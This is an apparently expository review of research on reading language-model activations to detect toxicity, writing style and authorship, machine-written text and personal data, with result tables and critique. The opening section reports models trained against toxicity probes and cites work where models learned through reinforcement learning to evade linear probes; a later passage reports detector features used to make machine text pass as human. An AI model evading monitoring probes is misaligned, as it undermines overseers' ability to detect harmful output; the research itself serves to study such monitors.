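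A probe becomes harder to reuse if developers train the model to lower the probe's toxicity score. The model might become less toxic, or its activations might change so that the probe no longer detects toxicity. This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once it is a target.

Wehner and Fritz tried two kinds of training on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. They had it respond to toxic comments from an online discussion data set, then trained linear probes to predict whether the RoBERTa classifier would label a response toxic.

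In preference training, the model wrote five responses to each comment. A probe picked the least and most toxic of the five, and the model then learned to prefer the least toxic. For comparison, the researchers also let the RoBERTa classifier do the picking. In the other experiment, the model learned to predict the toxic comments themselves, as it might when a developer trains on unfiltered text from the internet, with the probe's estimate added as a penalty:

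loss = prediction error + λ × probability of toxicity according to the probe

They then checked three sets of probes on the trained model. The "used" probes had been part of its training, the "unused" probes had not and were fitted on separate data, and the "new" probes were fitted on the trained model's activations.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, used probes | AUROC, unused probes | AUROC, new probes |
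|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, chosen by text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences, chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences, chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

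Before training, about 23% of responses were toxic. Preference training with a probe lowered this to 14% or 15%, and the probes could still detect toxicity afterwards. Training with the text classifier lowered it to 11%, but the same classifier also rated the final responses, so that model was evaluated with the measure it had been trained on.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training encourages the model to keep toxic and harmless responses distinct internally. A simpler explanation is that the probe only sorted the responses before training began, so the training never directly targeted the activations that the probe reads. The penalty does target them, and the probes used in that training lost a little accuracy. New probes recovered it, so toxicity was still easy to read from the activations, in a slightly different direction.

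The penalty reduced toxicity only slightly, from 38% to 35%, a difference of three responses on the 100 comments tested. The researchers ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy. They think the penalty mostly lowered all the probe's scores without changing their order. Such a shift would not change AUROC, but a detector with a fixed threshold would start to miss toxic responses.

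Probes may work less well under stronger training pressure. Wehner and Fritz cite a study by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade ordinary linear probes through reinforcement learning, where a model practises a task and learns from rewards. Probes that used attention or took the maximum over tokens were harder to evade.

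## Can hidden activations identify writing style and authorship?

A single word is rarely enough to identify who wrote a message, though one insult can make the message toxic. Style consists of small choices that a writer repeats across subjects, such as using "could not" instead of "couldn't" or putting a comma before every "and". The same choices should appear in a person's film reviews and in their complaint to a bank.

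There are three related tasks. In attribution, a detector picks the most likely author of a text from a list of candidates. In verification, it decides whether two texts have the same author. The third task is to recognise a named style, such as formal or Shakespearean English, which the guided sparse autoencoder did. A detector that succeeds at one task may fail at another. Wang (2026), in *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, a survey of work up to September 2026, points out that a detector that separates formal from informal writing may still be unable to tell authors apart.

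The definition assumes that something stays the same, which some linguists doubt. Wang describes an argument by Jack Grieve, who compared two columnists at the same newspaper. One told stories about past events, while the other explained things in sentences heavy with nouns. Grieve thinks detectors pick up differences of this kind, which depend on what a writer is trying to do in a particular situation. If so, these differences may not carry over to the writer's private emails.

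### How an authorship representation is trained

Style is too complex for people to label by hand, but websites record who wrote each post. Developers use these records to fine-tune an encoder, a language model that turns a text into vectors instead of continuing it. Unlike training a probe, fine-tuning changes the weights of the whole network. The fine-tuned encoder turns each text into an authorship representation, a vector that should be close to the vectors of other texts by the same person.

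Each training step starts from one text, the anchor a. It needs a second text by the same author, the positive p, and texts by other authors, the negatives n. If s(a, p) is the similarity of two texts' vectors, the contrastive loss is

loss = −log( exp(s(a, p) / τ) / [exp(s(a, p) / τ) + Σ exp(s(a, n) / τ)] )

where the sum runs over the negatives and the temperature τ controls how much the most similar negatives dominate.

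Suppose τ is 0.1, the positive has a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor, and two negatives have similarities of 0.6 and 0.1. The fraction inside the logarithm is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, almost all of it due to the first negative. If training lowers that negative's similarity to 0.3, the loss falls to about 0.01. Training therefore pulls texts by the same author together and pushes texts by different authors apart, most strongly when they are easy to confuse.

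The loss has no term for style, so if the anchor and the positive are both about football and the negatives are not, the encoder can lower the loss by recognising the topic.

### Where in the network the signal appears

Most authorship encoders use only the last layer. In *Layered Insights*, Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier layers also contain useful information about style. They modified LUAR, an authorship model built on a small six-layer encoder, to produce seven vectors for each text, one from the initial token embeddings and one from each layer. Each vector has its own contrastive loss, and the model combines the seven similarities to compare two texts.

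They trained models on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction, then tested each model on all three. The table shows recall at 8, which is how often the correct author was among the top eight candidates. The word-frequency scores come from earlier work on LUAR.

| Trained on | Tested on | Word frequencies | Last layer (LUAR) | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 10.3% | 69.7% | 67.9% |
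| Amazon | Amazon | 31.6% | 82.5% | 84.7% |
| Fan fiction | Fan fiction | 31.4% | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Reddit | Amazon | 43.7% | 71.8% | 72.6% |
| Reddit | Fan fiction | 25.2% | 42.5% | 43.3% |
| Amazon | Reddit | 7.7% | 22.7% | 26.9% |
| Amazon | Fan fiction | 26.0% | 34.6% | 39.2% |
| Fan fiction | Reddit | 7.0% | 14.6% | 21.1% |
| Fan fiction | Amazon | 21.5% | 37.1% | 56.7% |

Using all the layers helped in all six tests on an unfamiliar kind of text, but in only one of the three tests on a familiar kind. On Reddit, both neural models did much better than word frequencies. On Amazon reviews, word frequencies alone did surprisingly well, probably because each person tends to review similar products.

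Alshomary and colleagues removed the layers from the comparison one at a time to see what each contributed. In the model trained on fan fiction, removing the starting vectors or any of the first three layers hurt performance on Reddit and Amazon but improved it on fan fiction. The last three layers mattered most for fan fiction. The models trained on Reddit and Amazon showed a broadly similar pattern.

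When the researchers trained the fan-fiction model without the starting vectors, its recall on Amazon fell from 56.7% to 53.0%. These vectors contain no context, so part of what carries over to unfamiliar text is an author's choice of words and punctuation.

A second study suggests that the method of comparing texts matters more than the choice of layer. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, examined models with the same encoder, training data and contrastive loss. The data were passages from academic papers. The anchor and positive passages came from different papers by the same team, and the negative passage came from another team in the same field.

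One model averages its token vectors and compares the averages. Another uses late interaction, which finds the best match in text p for each token in text a and adds up the similarities:

s(a, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

where hᵢ is the vector of a token in a, hⱼ is the vector of a token in p, and cos is the cosine similarity. The model that averages had the correct team among its top 20 candidates 12.1% of the time, compared with 48.5% for late interaction. E5, an encoder trained for search and never for authorship, reached 16.7%, so on this measure authorship training combined with averaging was worse than no authorship training.

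Kulumba and colleagues first checked whether the better model simply contained more information about style. At every layer, they trained linear probes to predict measurements such as average word length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "the". The probes did equally well on all the models, including E5. In each model, the best probe for word length explained about 58% of the variation between passages. A short program can compute word length exactly, so the probes were useful only for comparing models.

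The researchers then looked for the layer at which the information starts to affect the ranking. They ran a passage by the wrong team through the encoder, replaced the activations at one layer with those from a passage by the right team, and ran the later layers as usual. The model that averages recovered the correct ranking in more than 75% of cases from layer 10, while the late-interaction model did so only from layer 16.

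They attribute this to how training corrects individual tokens. Averaging 130 tokens gives each one 1/130 of the correction, whether or not it carries information about the author. The encoder must therefore spread the evidence across the whole passage fairly early, so that averaging doesn't erase it. Late interaction corrects only the tokens that were best matches, which lets the encoder keep refining them in later layers. Early in training, the late-interaction model relied on layers 5 to 10, perhaps because it was matching identical words. It later relied on layer 19 and above, as matching identical words stopped being enough.

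The difference in accuracy is better supported than the layer numbers. The test used only 148 sets of passages and one encoder. Replacing every token's activations at a layer would also have given the later layers exactly what they receive for the right team's passage, which would have restored the correct ranking at any layer. The researchers must therefore have replaced only some of the activations, and the results depend on which ones they left in place.

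### How subject matter passes for style

Suppose Ana writes only about football, in long sentences, and Ben writes only about cooking, in short ones. A linear detector reads two numbers. The first is 1 for football and −1 for cooking, and the second is 1 for long sentences and −1 for short ones. Both separate the authors perfectly in the training data, so training has no reason to prefer sentence length. Suppose the detector ends up with

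score = 1 × subject + 0.2 × sentence length

and names Ana when the score is positive.

| Text | Subject | Sentence length | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on football | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | Ana |
| Ben on cooking | −1 | −1 | −1.2 | Ben |
| Ana on cooking | −1 | 1 | −0.8 | Ben (wrong) |
| Ben on football | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | Ana (wrong) |

When the authors swap subjects, the detector goes from always right to always wrong. Testing it on a third subject would not reveal this problem. If both authors wrote about gardening, which has a subject value of 0, their scores would be 0.2 and −0.2, and the detector would be right again.

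Wang reports that Bischoff and colleagues ran a swap like this with fan fiction, testing each author on a fictional world absent from that author's training data. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for a simple classifier based on three-character sequences, and from 98.9% to 67.4% for another type.

Authorship verification models can also rely on topic instead of style. Wegmann and colleagues trained a model on Reddit comments without controlling for topic. Its AUROC was 0.79 when the pairs of comments by different authors could come from anywhere on the site, but only 0.58 when both comments in those pairs came from the same conversation. Most of the model's apparent skill came from detecting differences in topic.

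Grammatical words also vary with subject, so ignoring nouns does not solve the problem. Mikros and Argiri studied two Greek journalists and found that subject affected four of ten very common function words (words like "the" and "of"). But they also found evidence of style that does not depend on subject. When they kept only 22 measurements that seemed unaffected by subject, a classifier could no longer tell articles about culture from articles about politics, but its accuracy at telling the journalists apart fell only from 96% to 93%.

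A change of genre can make authorship attribution harder than a change of subject does. In an experiment where 21 students each wrote on six subjects in six genres, attribution was 94% accurate on a subject left out of training and 82% on a genre left out.

### Removing the subject

An early remedy was to hide the words that reveal a text's topic. In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) trained some models on text with the nouns hidden, and others on text with the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and most adverbs hidden. The stricter version hid nearly half of all words, and would turn "My neighbour quietly repaired the old bicycle before lunch" into "My X X X the X X before X".

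The researchers tested these models on unmasked text. Hiding only nouns barely changed how well the models ranked authors and sometimes improved it. The stricter masking usually made it slightly worse. An encoder can therefore learn to identify authors with little information about the topic, but one trained on full text may still use the topic. On a large set of Amazon reviews, another study described in Wang's survey found that a model given only the content words verified authorship about as well as a model that could not see them. According to the 2023 study, it is doubtful that anyone can remove all the content from a text and keep its style.

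A more recent approach gives style and content separate vectors. In *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, Man, Pham and colleagues (2026) first trained a style encoder with a contrastive loss on 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors. They chose negative examples that shared many words with the anchor document, so that the encoder could not tell the two apart by vocabulary alone.

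They then added a second encoder for content and trained the two together. A language model had to rebuild each document from its style and content vectors, so the two vectors together had to preserve most of the information. It also had to judge whether two style vectors came from the same author and whether two content vectors came from texts on similar subjects, and explain its answers. The training pairs included texts by one author on different subjects and texts by different authors on the same subject. A subject detector gets these pairs wrong, as with Ana and Ben after the swap.

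On five collections of very different texts, including board-game reviews and technical questions, the full method averaged 72.2% recall at 8. Recall was 52.7% with the first stage alone and 58.3% with one shared encoder in place of two. The gain over the shared encoder was much smaller on mean reciprocal rank (47.3% against 44.5%), which gives most credit for ranking the correct author first. Separation therefore helped more with placing the correct author in the top eight than with ranking that author first. Better retrieval is only indirect evidence that the style vector contains no subject matter. Training a probe to predict the subject from that vector would test this directly.

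EDITORS instead removes content from the hidden activations of an ordinary language model. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, describe a method with three main steps:

1. A language model rewrites each training text as plain statements that keep the facts and lose the author's phrasing. The researchers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to predict these statements.
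2. They find the directions in the activations to which this adapter responds most strongly, and treat them as directions for content. They then discard the adapter.
3. They train a new adapter to name the author from the original texts, while removing the content directions from the activations that enter selected attention layers.

For one direction v of length 1, the removal is

x′ = x − (v · x) v

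If the activation x is (2, −1) and the content direction v is (0.8, 0.6), then v · x is 1 and the new activation is (1.2, −1.6). Its dot product with v is 0, so a linear detector can no longer get any information from that direction.

With Llama 3.1 8B, EDITORS raised accuracy on all five test sets compared with ordinary fine-tuning:

| Test set | Authors | Ordinary fine-tuning | EDITORS |
|---|---|---|---|
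| News | 10 | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| News | 50 | 67.3% | 80.4% |
| Blogs | 10 | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Blogs | 50 | 65.3% | 83.8% |
| Literature | 30 | 75.7% | 82.3% |

Accuracy also rose for the six other models tested, by an average of 3 to 19 percentage points. However, some of the comparison scores look unreliable. Qwen3.5-9B with ordinary fine-tuning was 52.5% accurate with ten news authors but 74.4% accurate with fifty, which should be harder. Accuracy also depends heavily on the model. Mistral 7B with ordinary fine-tuning reached 80.5% on the fifty news authors, about the same as Llama with EDITORS.

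The higher accuracy also doesn't prove that EDITORS relies on style. The researchers deliberately remove only some content directions, because content helps to identify authors. The final adapter also starts from one briefly trained on the unaltered texts. A direct test would require a data set in which different authors express the same content, which the researchers acknowledge they did not have.

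### Detecting machine-written text

Detecting machine-written text by its style is also a form of authorship attribution, with two candidates, human and machine. Schools and publishers already use such detectors to make accusations, so it matters whether anyone can check why a detector flagged a text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) presents detectors whose inputs all have plain-language descriptions.

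The researchers ran each text through Gemma 2 2B and fed the residual stream at four layers into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They recorded each SAE feature's highest value in the text. A Gemini model wrote a description of each feature from sample passages, then used only that description to predict how strongly the feature would activate on 50 other documents. The researchers kept the features whose predicted and actual activations had a rank correlation of at least 0.7, and trained a logistic classifier on them.

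The training data came from 41 language models and many human writers. The table shows the share of machine-written texts that each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written ones. The last two columns show results on new kinds of text.

| Detector | Familiar data | COLING test | RAID test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style measurements (over 930, such as punctuation) | 36.2% | 33.6% | 43.6% |
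| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned as a text classifier | 98.9% | 53.2% | 74.9% |
| SAE features from the fine-tuned model | 96.7% | 49.1% | 64.5% |
| SAE features from the original model | 75.5% | 61.3% | 78.6% |
| The same, with SAEs further trained on this data | 81.4% | 89.2% | 84.4% |

The fine-tuned classifier was almost perfect on familiar data but missed nearly half of the machine-written texts in the COLING test. Features from the original model did worse on familiar data but better on new data. Earlier studies, in which SAE features did badly on unfamiliar text, compared them with probes on raw activations, whereas Dugan and colleagues compare them mainly with a fine-tuned network. This difference may explain why the results appear to conflict. The features' advantage on new data may come from leaving the language model unchanged, in which case a plain linear probe on the same activations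 might do just as well.

The descriptions were most useful for explaining suspiciously good results. On academic peer reviews, every detector trained for the task was almost perfect. One feature responded to double colons after bold headings, which appeared in 54,293 reviews written by GPT-4o and 11 written by people. Another responded to a closing bracket followed by a full stop, which appeared in 45,779 human reviews and 30 machine-written ones. A detector that relies on such details could fail if the formatting changes. The descriptions let an auditor spot these features and decide whether to remove them. On the mixed data, the leading features from the original model included web-page code and software licences, which relate more to where a text came from than to who wrote it.

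Dugan and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions match what the detector does. They had Gemini rewrite texts to remove one described feature at a time, and measured the change in the detector's score. The rank correlation between a feature's expected and actual effect was about 0.8 for peer reviews but between 0.41 and 0.62 for the mixed data, so explanations there are less dependable. Some descriptions were too broad. For example, a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello" might get the description "the name Tom", and the automatic check would miss the error if "Tom" never appeared in the data without "Hello" before it.

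A detector that gives readable reasons for its decisions also helps people avoid detection. At most 8.7% of machine-written texts passed as human after Gemini rewrote them with only a general instruction to make them sound more human. Between 60% and 100% passed when Gemini had the detector's list of active features and three rounds of rewriting.

### Using only output probabilities

Two studies from October 2025 identify authors using only the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words of a text, without reading the model's hidden activations. They assume that a model that has learned an author's style should predict that author's writing more easily.

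Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small model from scratch for each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. Each model saw about 643,000 tokens of its author's work. The researchers then gave every model a book left out of training and measured its average loss per token:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log(probability of each token)

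They stopped training each model at a loss of 3.0, which means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 5%. The model with the lowest loss on the new book correctly identified the author in all ten repetitions, which used different books and samples.

The method also supported the accepted view that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth Oz book, which first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name. The model trained on Thompson's Oz books predicted the text better than the one trained on Baum's. Both authors wrote about Oz, so the setting alone cannot explain the result.

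Subject matter still generally seems to contribute. The researchers repeated the experiment with parts of the text hidden. The models reliably recognised their own author for six of the eight novelists from content words alone, for five from function words alone, and for three from parts of speech such as "noun" and "verb". Perfect accuracy with eight authors and whole books is also weak evidence of how well the method would work on short anonymous posts.

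Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, avoid training a model for each author. They first have a language model rewrite each text in a neutral style. They then show a model one text by a candidate author next to its neutral version, followed by the neutral version of the disputed text, and measure how well the model predicts the original:

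score(t₂ | t₁) = log P(t₂ | N(t₂), t₁, N(t₁))

Here t₂ is the disputed text, t₁ is the candidate's text and N(t) is the neutral version of t. The neutral version supplies most of the content, so the model mainly has to predict the phrasing. If Ana's text makes the original phrasing more probable than Ben's does, the method attributes the disputed text to Ana.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method was 89% accurate on one set of English fan fiction, compared with 76% for the best contrastive encoder. On corporate emails, the same model was only 21% accurate and the best encoder 20%. In verification, the method did best with a 24-billion-parameter model. Its largest lead was on a set of fan fiction, where its F1 was 0.85 and the best encoder's was 0.77. The lead was smaller on Reddit data chosen so that topic gave little clue to authorship. In two tests on that data, the method's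 F1 scores were 0.68 and 0.69, compared with 0.64 and 0.65 for the best encoder.

The comparison favours the probability method because its models were far larger than most of the encoders. The method's best verification scores also required calibration on texts from the same source as the test data, which an investigator might not have. It also takes more computation, because a large model must process each pair of texts. An encoder computes one vector per text, and a new post's vector can be compared quickly with millions of stored ones. Neither study tested its method against EDITORS or a probe on the same data, so it is unclear whether hidden activations identify authors better than output probabilities do.

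### What this means for anonymous writers

Identifying a writer from style can be useful without perfect accuracy, because an investigator who already has other clues may need only a shortlist. Wang reports that in 2012 Narayanan and colleagues used 1,188 measurements of style to compare three blog posts with the work of 100,000 bloggers. The correct blogger ranked first in 20% of cases. Alshomary and colleagues trained an encoder on Amazon reviews. In a test set of 35,000 Amazon reviewers, it ranked the correct person in the top eight 85% of the time.

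These results overstate the risk to someone who writes under a real name in one place and anonymously in another. Alshomary and colleagues tested a Reddit model on Amazon reviews, but both samples from each test author were Amazon reviews, so they did not test whether the model could match a person's Reddit comments with the same person's reviews. Results are also much weaker under difficult conditions. On a 2026 benchmark with ten languages and 66 genres, the best of 50 models had the correct author in its top five only 26% of the time. In one set of German reviews, verification had an F1 of 0.90 for texts written within a year of each other, but 0.69 for texts written nine to ten years apart.

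A wrong match can harm someone who had nothing to do with the text. If investigators compared an anonymous post with 100,000 known writers, a verification detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly match about 1,000 of them. Alshomary and colleagues warn that false matches become more common on unfamiliar kinds of text. They note that the same technology could help trace the perpetrators of online hate crimes or censor legitimate speech.

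Writers can hide their style by having a language model rewrite their work. In a study by Malik and Awan that Wang describes, heavy rewriting lowered the LUAR encoder's accuracy at identifying bloggers by 66.5 percentage points, while a grammar corrector lowered it by 15. Heavy rewriting made no significant difference for Reuters journalists who each covered a fixed topic, because the encoder could still identify them by what they wrote about. Researchers studying style try to remove information about topic, but someone trying to unmask a writer would want to use it.

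## Can hidden activations find personal data in a text?

An author's style affects a whole text, but a name or an address takes up only a few tokens. A company that wants to remove such details from its customers' messages needs to know which words to delete, so its detector has to label every token rather than give each message a single score.

### Where a name begins and ends

In "Tell that idiot Mark Ellis at 14 Mill Lane that I've got my free bus pass", the detector should label "Mark Ellis" as a name, "14 Mill Lane" as an address and the other words as neither. Most systems label each word "begin", "inside" or "outside", so "14" begins the address, "Mill" and "Lane" are inside it, and "that" is outside.

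Researchers usually score whole items of personal data, such as an address, instead of separate tokens. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published in October 2025, uses two measures. An exact match means the detector marked exactly the right tokens. A partial match means it marked at least half of the item's tokens as some kind of personal data, even if it chose the wrong kind. For example, if the address is "14 Mill Road" and each word is one token, marking "14 Mill" gives a partial match but not an exact one, and marking only "14" gives neither.

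Neither exact nor partial matching measures exactly how well a detector protects privacy. If the address is "14 Mill Lane", a detector that marks "at 14 Mill Lane" fails the exact match even though it hides the whole address. A detector that marks only "14 Mill" passes the partial match but leaves "Lane" visible.

This task is harder with chatbots because they process text from left to right. At "14", the model has processed only "Tell that idiot Mark Ellis at 14", which could continue as an address ("14 Mill Lane") or a time ("14:30"). *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers* (Popovič and Färber, 2024) gives the example of "New York Film Festival". After "New York", the best label is a place, and only the later words show that the phrase names an event. A probe that labels each token separately may therefore split the phrase in two.

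The solution adds a second probe that reads attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. This probe uses the attention weights of the token just after a possible name to predict where the name began. The whole name then gets the label that the first probe gave to its last token, where the model had the most context. With GPT-2 XL, labeling each token separately gave an F1 of 71% on a standard set of news articles, and adding the second probe raised it to about 90%. On the held-out test articles, the full system reached 85%, compared with about 95% for the best fine-tuned text models.

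Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025), in *ToMMeR*, found that a very small probe can locate names early in a model. It computes a matching score for a pair of tokens i and j from their activations:

match(i, j) = cos(Q xᵢ, K xⱼ)

Q and K are small matrices learned in training, and cos is the cosine similarity. The probe combines five numbers to judge whether a name runs from token i to token j. Three are matching scores: the score between tokens i and j, and the highest and lowest scores between token j and the tokens after i. The other two are linear probe scores at token j and at the token after it. Like Popovič and Färber's system, the probe works better when it uses one more token before marking where a name ends.

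The version that reads layer 6 of Llama 3.2 1B has about 274,000 parameters. It found 93% of the labelled items in 13 English data sets without training on them. Only 23% of the phrases it marked matched those labels, largely because it also marks general terms such as "philosopher", which many data sets leave unlabelled. A language model that judged a sample of the marked phrases accepted more than 90% as genuine. The layer 6 version found 85% to 91% of the labelled items in Spanish, French and German, but only 41% in Chinese. Morand and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in tokenisation and to Llama's focus on English.

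These two studies show that a model's activations can be used to locate names in a text. A privacy filter also has to decide which names are private information, since "Marie Curie" in a history question is not.

### Rakuten's filter

Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer with more than 44 million monthly active users in Japan, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, this was to keep customers' data from reaching the companies that provide the models. The filter covered four kinds of data, compared with 24 in the guided SAE study, but it had to work on real traffic.

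The detector reads the activations of a second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than those of the model that answers the customer. Goodfire calls the second model a sidecar because it runs alongside the main one. This arrangement suits a retailer, which normally has no access to the internals of an outside provider's model. However, it loses much of the computational saving that probes usually offer, because the operator has to run the sidecar just to obtain its activations.

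The filter handles each message in four steps:

1. Divide the message into chunks of up to 128 tokens, with 32 tokens of overlap. Activations tend to grow in size as a text gets longer, which can confuse a probe trained on short texts.
2. Run each chunk through the sidecar and take the residual stream after layer 12 for every token.
3. Pass each activation through a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on English and Japanese web text.
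4. Have a classifier label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

For the last step, Goodfire used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. For comparison, it also trained classifiers on the raw activations. The best of these was XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Goodfire also tried attention probes on both kinds of input, and it fine-tuned DeBERTa, a text model much smaller than the sidecar.

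Messages from Rakuten's customers were too sensitive to train on, so all the training examples were synthetic texts written by a language model. Goodfire tested the detectors on similar synthetic texts, on a mixture that included texts formatted more like Rakuten's data, and on real messages in English and Japanese. The real messages varied more in format and length, and contained the four kinds of data in different proportions.

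Recall was lower on the real messages than on the synthetic texts, but it fell much less for the SAE probes than for the raw-activation probes. Attention probes lost less recall than the other raw-activation probes, but did worse than the SAE probes even after Goodfire had tried many settings and several designs. Goodfire concentrated on recall because a missed address is worse for Rakuten than an unnecessary deletion.

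The fine-tuned DeBERTa had about the same recall as the SAE probe on exact matches and higher recall on partial matches. A partial match fails when the detector misses more than half of an item's tokens, so DeBERTa left fewer names and addresses mostly exposed. Judging by this test alone, Rakuten could have used DeBERTa, the smaller text classifier.

Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that probes are more flexible. To add a new kind of data to a fine-tuned model, the operator has to train it further without harming what it already does, or run another model alongside it. An operator who already runs a sidecar can add another probe with almost no extra computation and leave the existing ones unchanged. The operator can also inspect the SAE features for signs that a probe relies on coincidences, though Goodfire did not publish its results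 on this.

Goodfire also compared the SAE probe with LLM judges. The probe had an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for the same Llama model when it was prompted to find the personal data itself. The activations therefore contained information that prompting did not elicit. However, some of the difference is due to the probe's training on labelled examples, since the judge was given only instructions. As judges, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 were about as accurate as the probe but cost about 10 times and 500 times as much to run, respectively.

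Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. Goodfire describes this as the first known use of SAEs by a business to guard a language model. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Ember, the platform used for the project. On its customer page, it advertises "best-in-class recall", although DeBERTa had higher recall on partial matches. It also gives the savings over LLM judges there as 15 to 500 times instead of 10 to 500.

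In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a small text classifier for personal data that anyone can download and run on a laptop. OpenAI first trained it to read from left to right like a chatbot, then converted it so that each token can also draw on the 128 tokens after it. Privacy Filter adds an "end" label and a label for single-token items, and picks the best valid sequence of labels for the whole text. For example, it can't mark "14" as the start of an address and "Lane" as its end while leaving out "Mill" in between. OpenAI warns that the boundaries the model finds can still be broken or misplaced in long or untidy text.

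OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter had an F1 of 96% on a large synthetic benchmark. On a specialised task, its F1 was 54% at first and rose to 96% after fine-tuning on a small amount of data. Text classifiers can therefore also lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, and a benchmark score does not show how well Privacy Filter would work on Rakuten's messages.

A single F1 score can also hide serious gaps. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested five text-based detectors on 1,000 records in 25 languages. The rule-based detector found only 7% of the items in the most sensitive categories, the categories that LLMs handled best. An operator considering a probe would need the same breakdown of its results by kind of data and language.

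### Why SAE probes did better here

Goodfire had not expected its SAE probes to win, since most earlier comparisons favoured raw activations, especially on unfamiliar data. It suggests four possible reasons:

- **Distribution shift:** the change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier studies, or of a different kind.
- **SAE size:** its SAE had 8 times as many features as the activation has entries, while most earlier ones had 32 times as many. A larger SAE may split one concept into several narrow features, and a probe trained on few examples may learn only some of them.
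- **Labels for each token:** earlier studies classified whole prompts, often using the highest value of each feature anywhere in the text.
- **Japanese:** Llama 3.1 does not officially support Japanese, and the earlier studies that Goodfire discusses used English.

Goodfire's own tests give some support to the last explanation. On texts like the training data, SAE probes beat raw-activation probes in Japanese and in the bilingual set, but not in English. But the Japanese test also used a different version of Llama and a different SAE.

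Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, gave another reason in the 2026 Latent Space podcast interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. Deng said that raw-activation probes had often done better in the company's other work, on targets such as hallucinations and harmful intent, but that the Rakuten data were noisier. The SAE learns its features without labels, so wrong labels cannot damage them.

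Goodfire tested the effect of noise by mislabeling between 1% and 50% of the training data, for instance by marking part of a name as an address. SAE probes generally did better than raw-activation probes at every noise level, including in English. Kantamneni and colleagues also mislabeled up to half of their examples but found no such advantage, so noise alone does not explain why the two studies disagree.

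The choice of classifier may also contribute to the gap between SAE features and raw activations. A decision tree tests one number at a time, which suits SAE features because each may correspond to a concept. It suits raw activations less well because their information is spread over many entries. Attention probes, which weigh all the entries together, did better on raw activations, but a gap remained, so the choice of classifier can explain only part of it.

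Mark Bissell, another Goodfire employee, said in the same interview that the way Japanese text breaks into tokens caused many bugs in the Rakuten work. A detector that labels tokens has to map its labels back to characters before anyone can delete an address, and the address may start in the middle of a token.

### One verdict for a long document

Sometimes an operator only needs to know whether a text contains personal data. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, imagine a company that collects users' messages to improve its model and wants to leave out any that contain personal data. The company can discard the whole message, so it doesn't need to find which words are personal.

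The method uses a small module that many recent models already include for speculative decoding. The module predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them together, which is faster than generating one token at a time. The module normally receives the main model's latest activation and the vector for the newest token. The probe replaces that token's vector with one learned in training, runs the module once, and applies a linear classifier to the result.

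The learned vector works much like the question in a suffix probe. It causes the module to gather relevant information from the whole text through attention, but only the small module has to process the vector. For Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, the learned vector and the classifier have 4,096 numbers each, or about 8,200 trained parameters in total.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on long documents cut to 2,048 tokens. Into half of them they inserted a synthetic document containing personal data. They trained three probes on 1,000 examples and tested them on 100:

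| Probe | What it reads | Trained parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | Average activation, last layer | 8.4 million | 72% |
| MultiMax | Every token, layer 16 | 412,000 | 100% |
| Speculative probe | Every token, through the extra module | 8,200 | 100% |

The first probe does badly because mean pooling lets the rest of the document outweigh the inserted passage. MultiMax avoids this by taking the highest score of any token, and the speculative probe's attention can concentrate on a few tokens.

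A perfect score on 100 test items is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The gap between 72% and 100% is too large to be chance, but the test cannot show which of the other two probes is better. The averaging probe also read a different layer, so pooling may not explain the whole gap.

A more serious problem is that only the documents with personal data contained an inserted text. A probe could have scored 100% by detecting that a synthetic document interrupts the original one, without detecting names or addresses. To rule this out, the researchers would need to insert similar texts without personal data into the other half of the documents.

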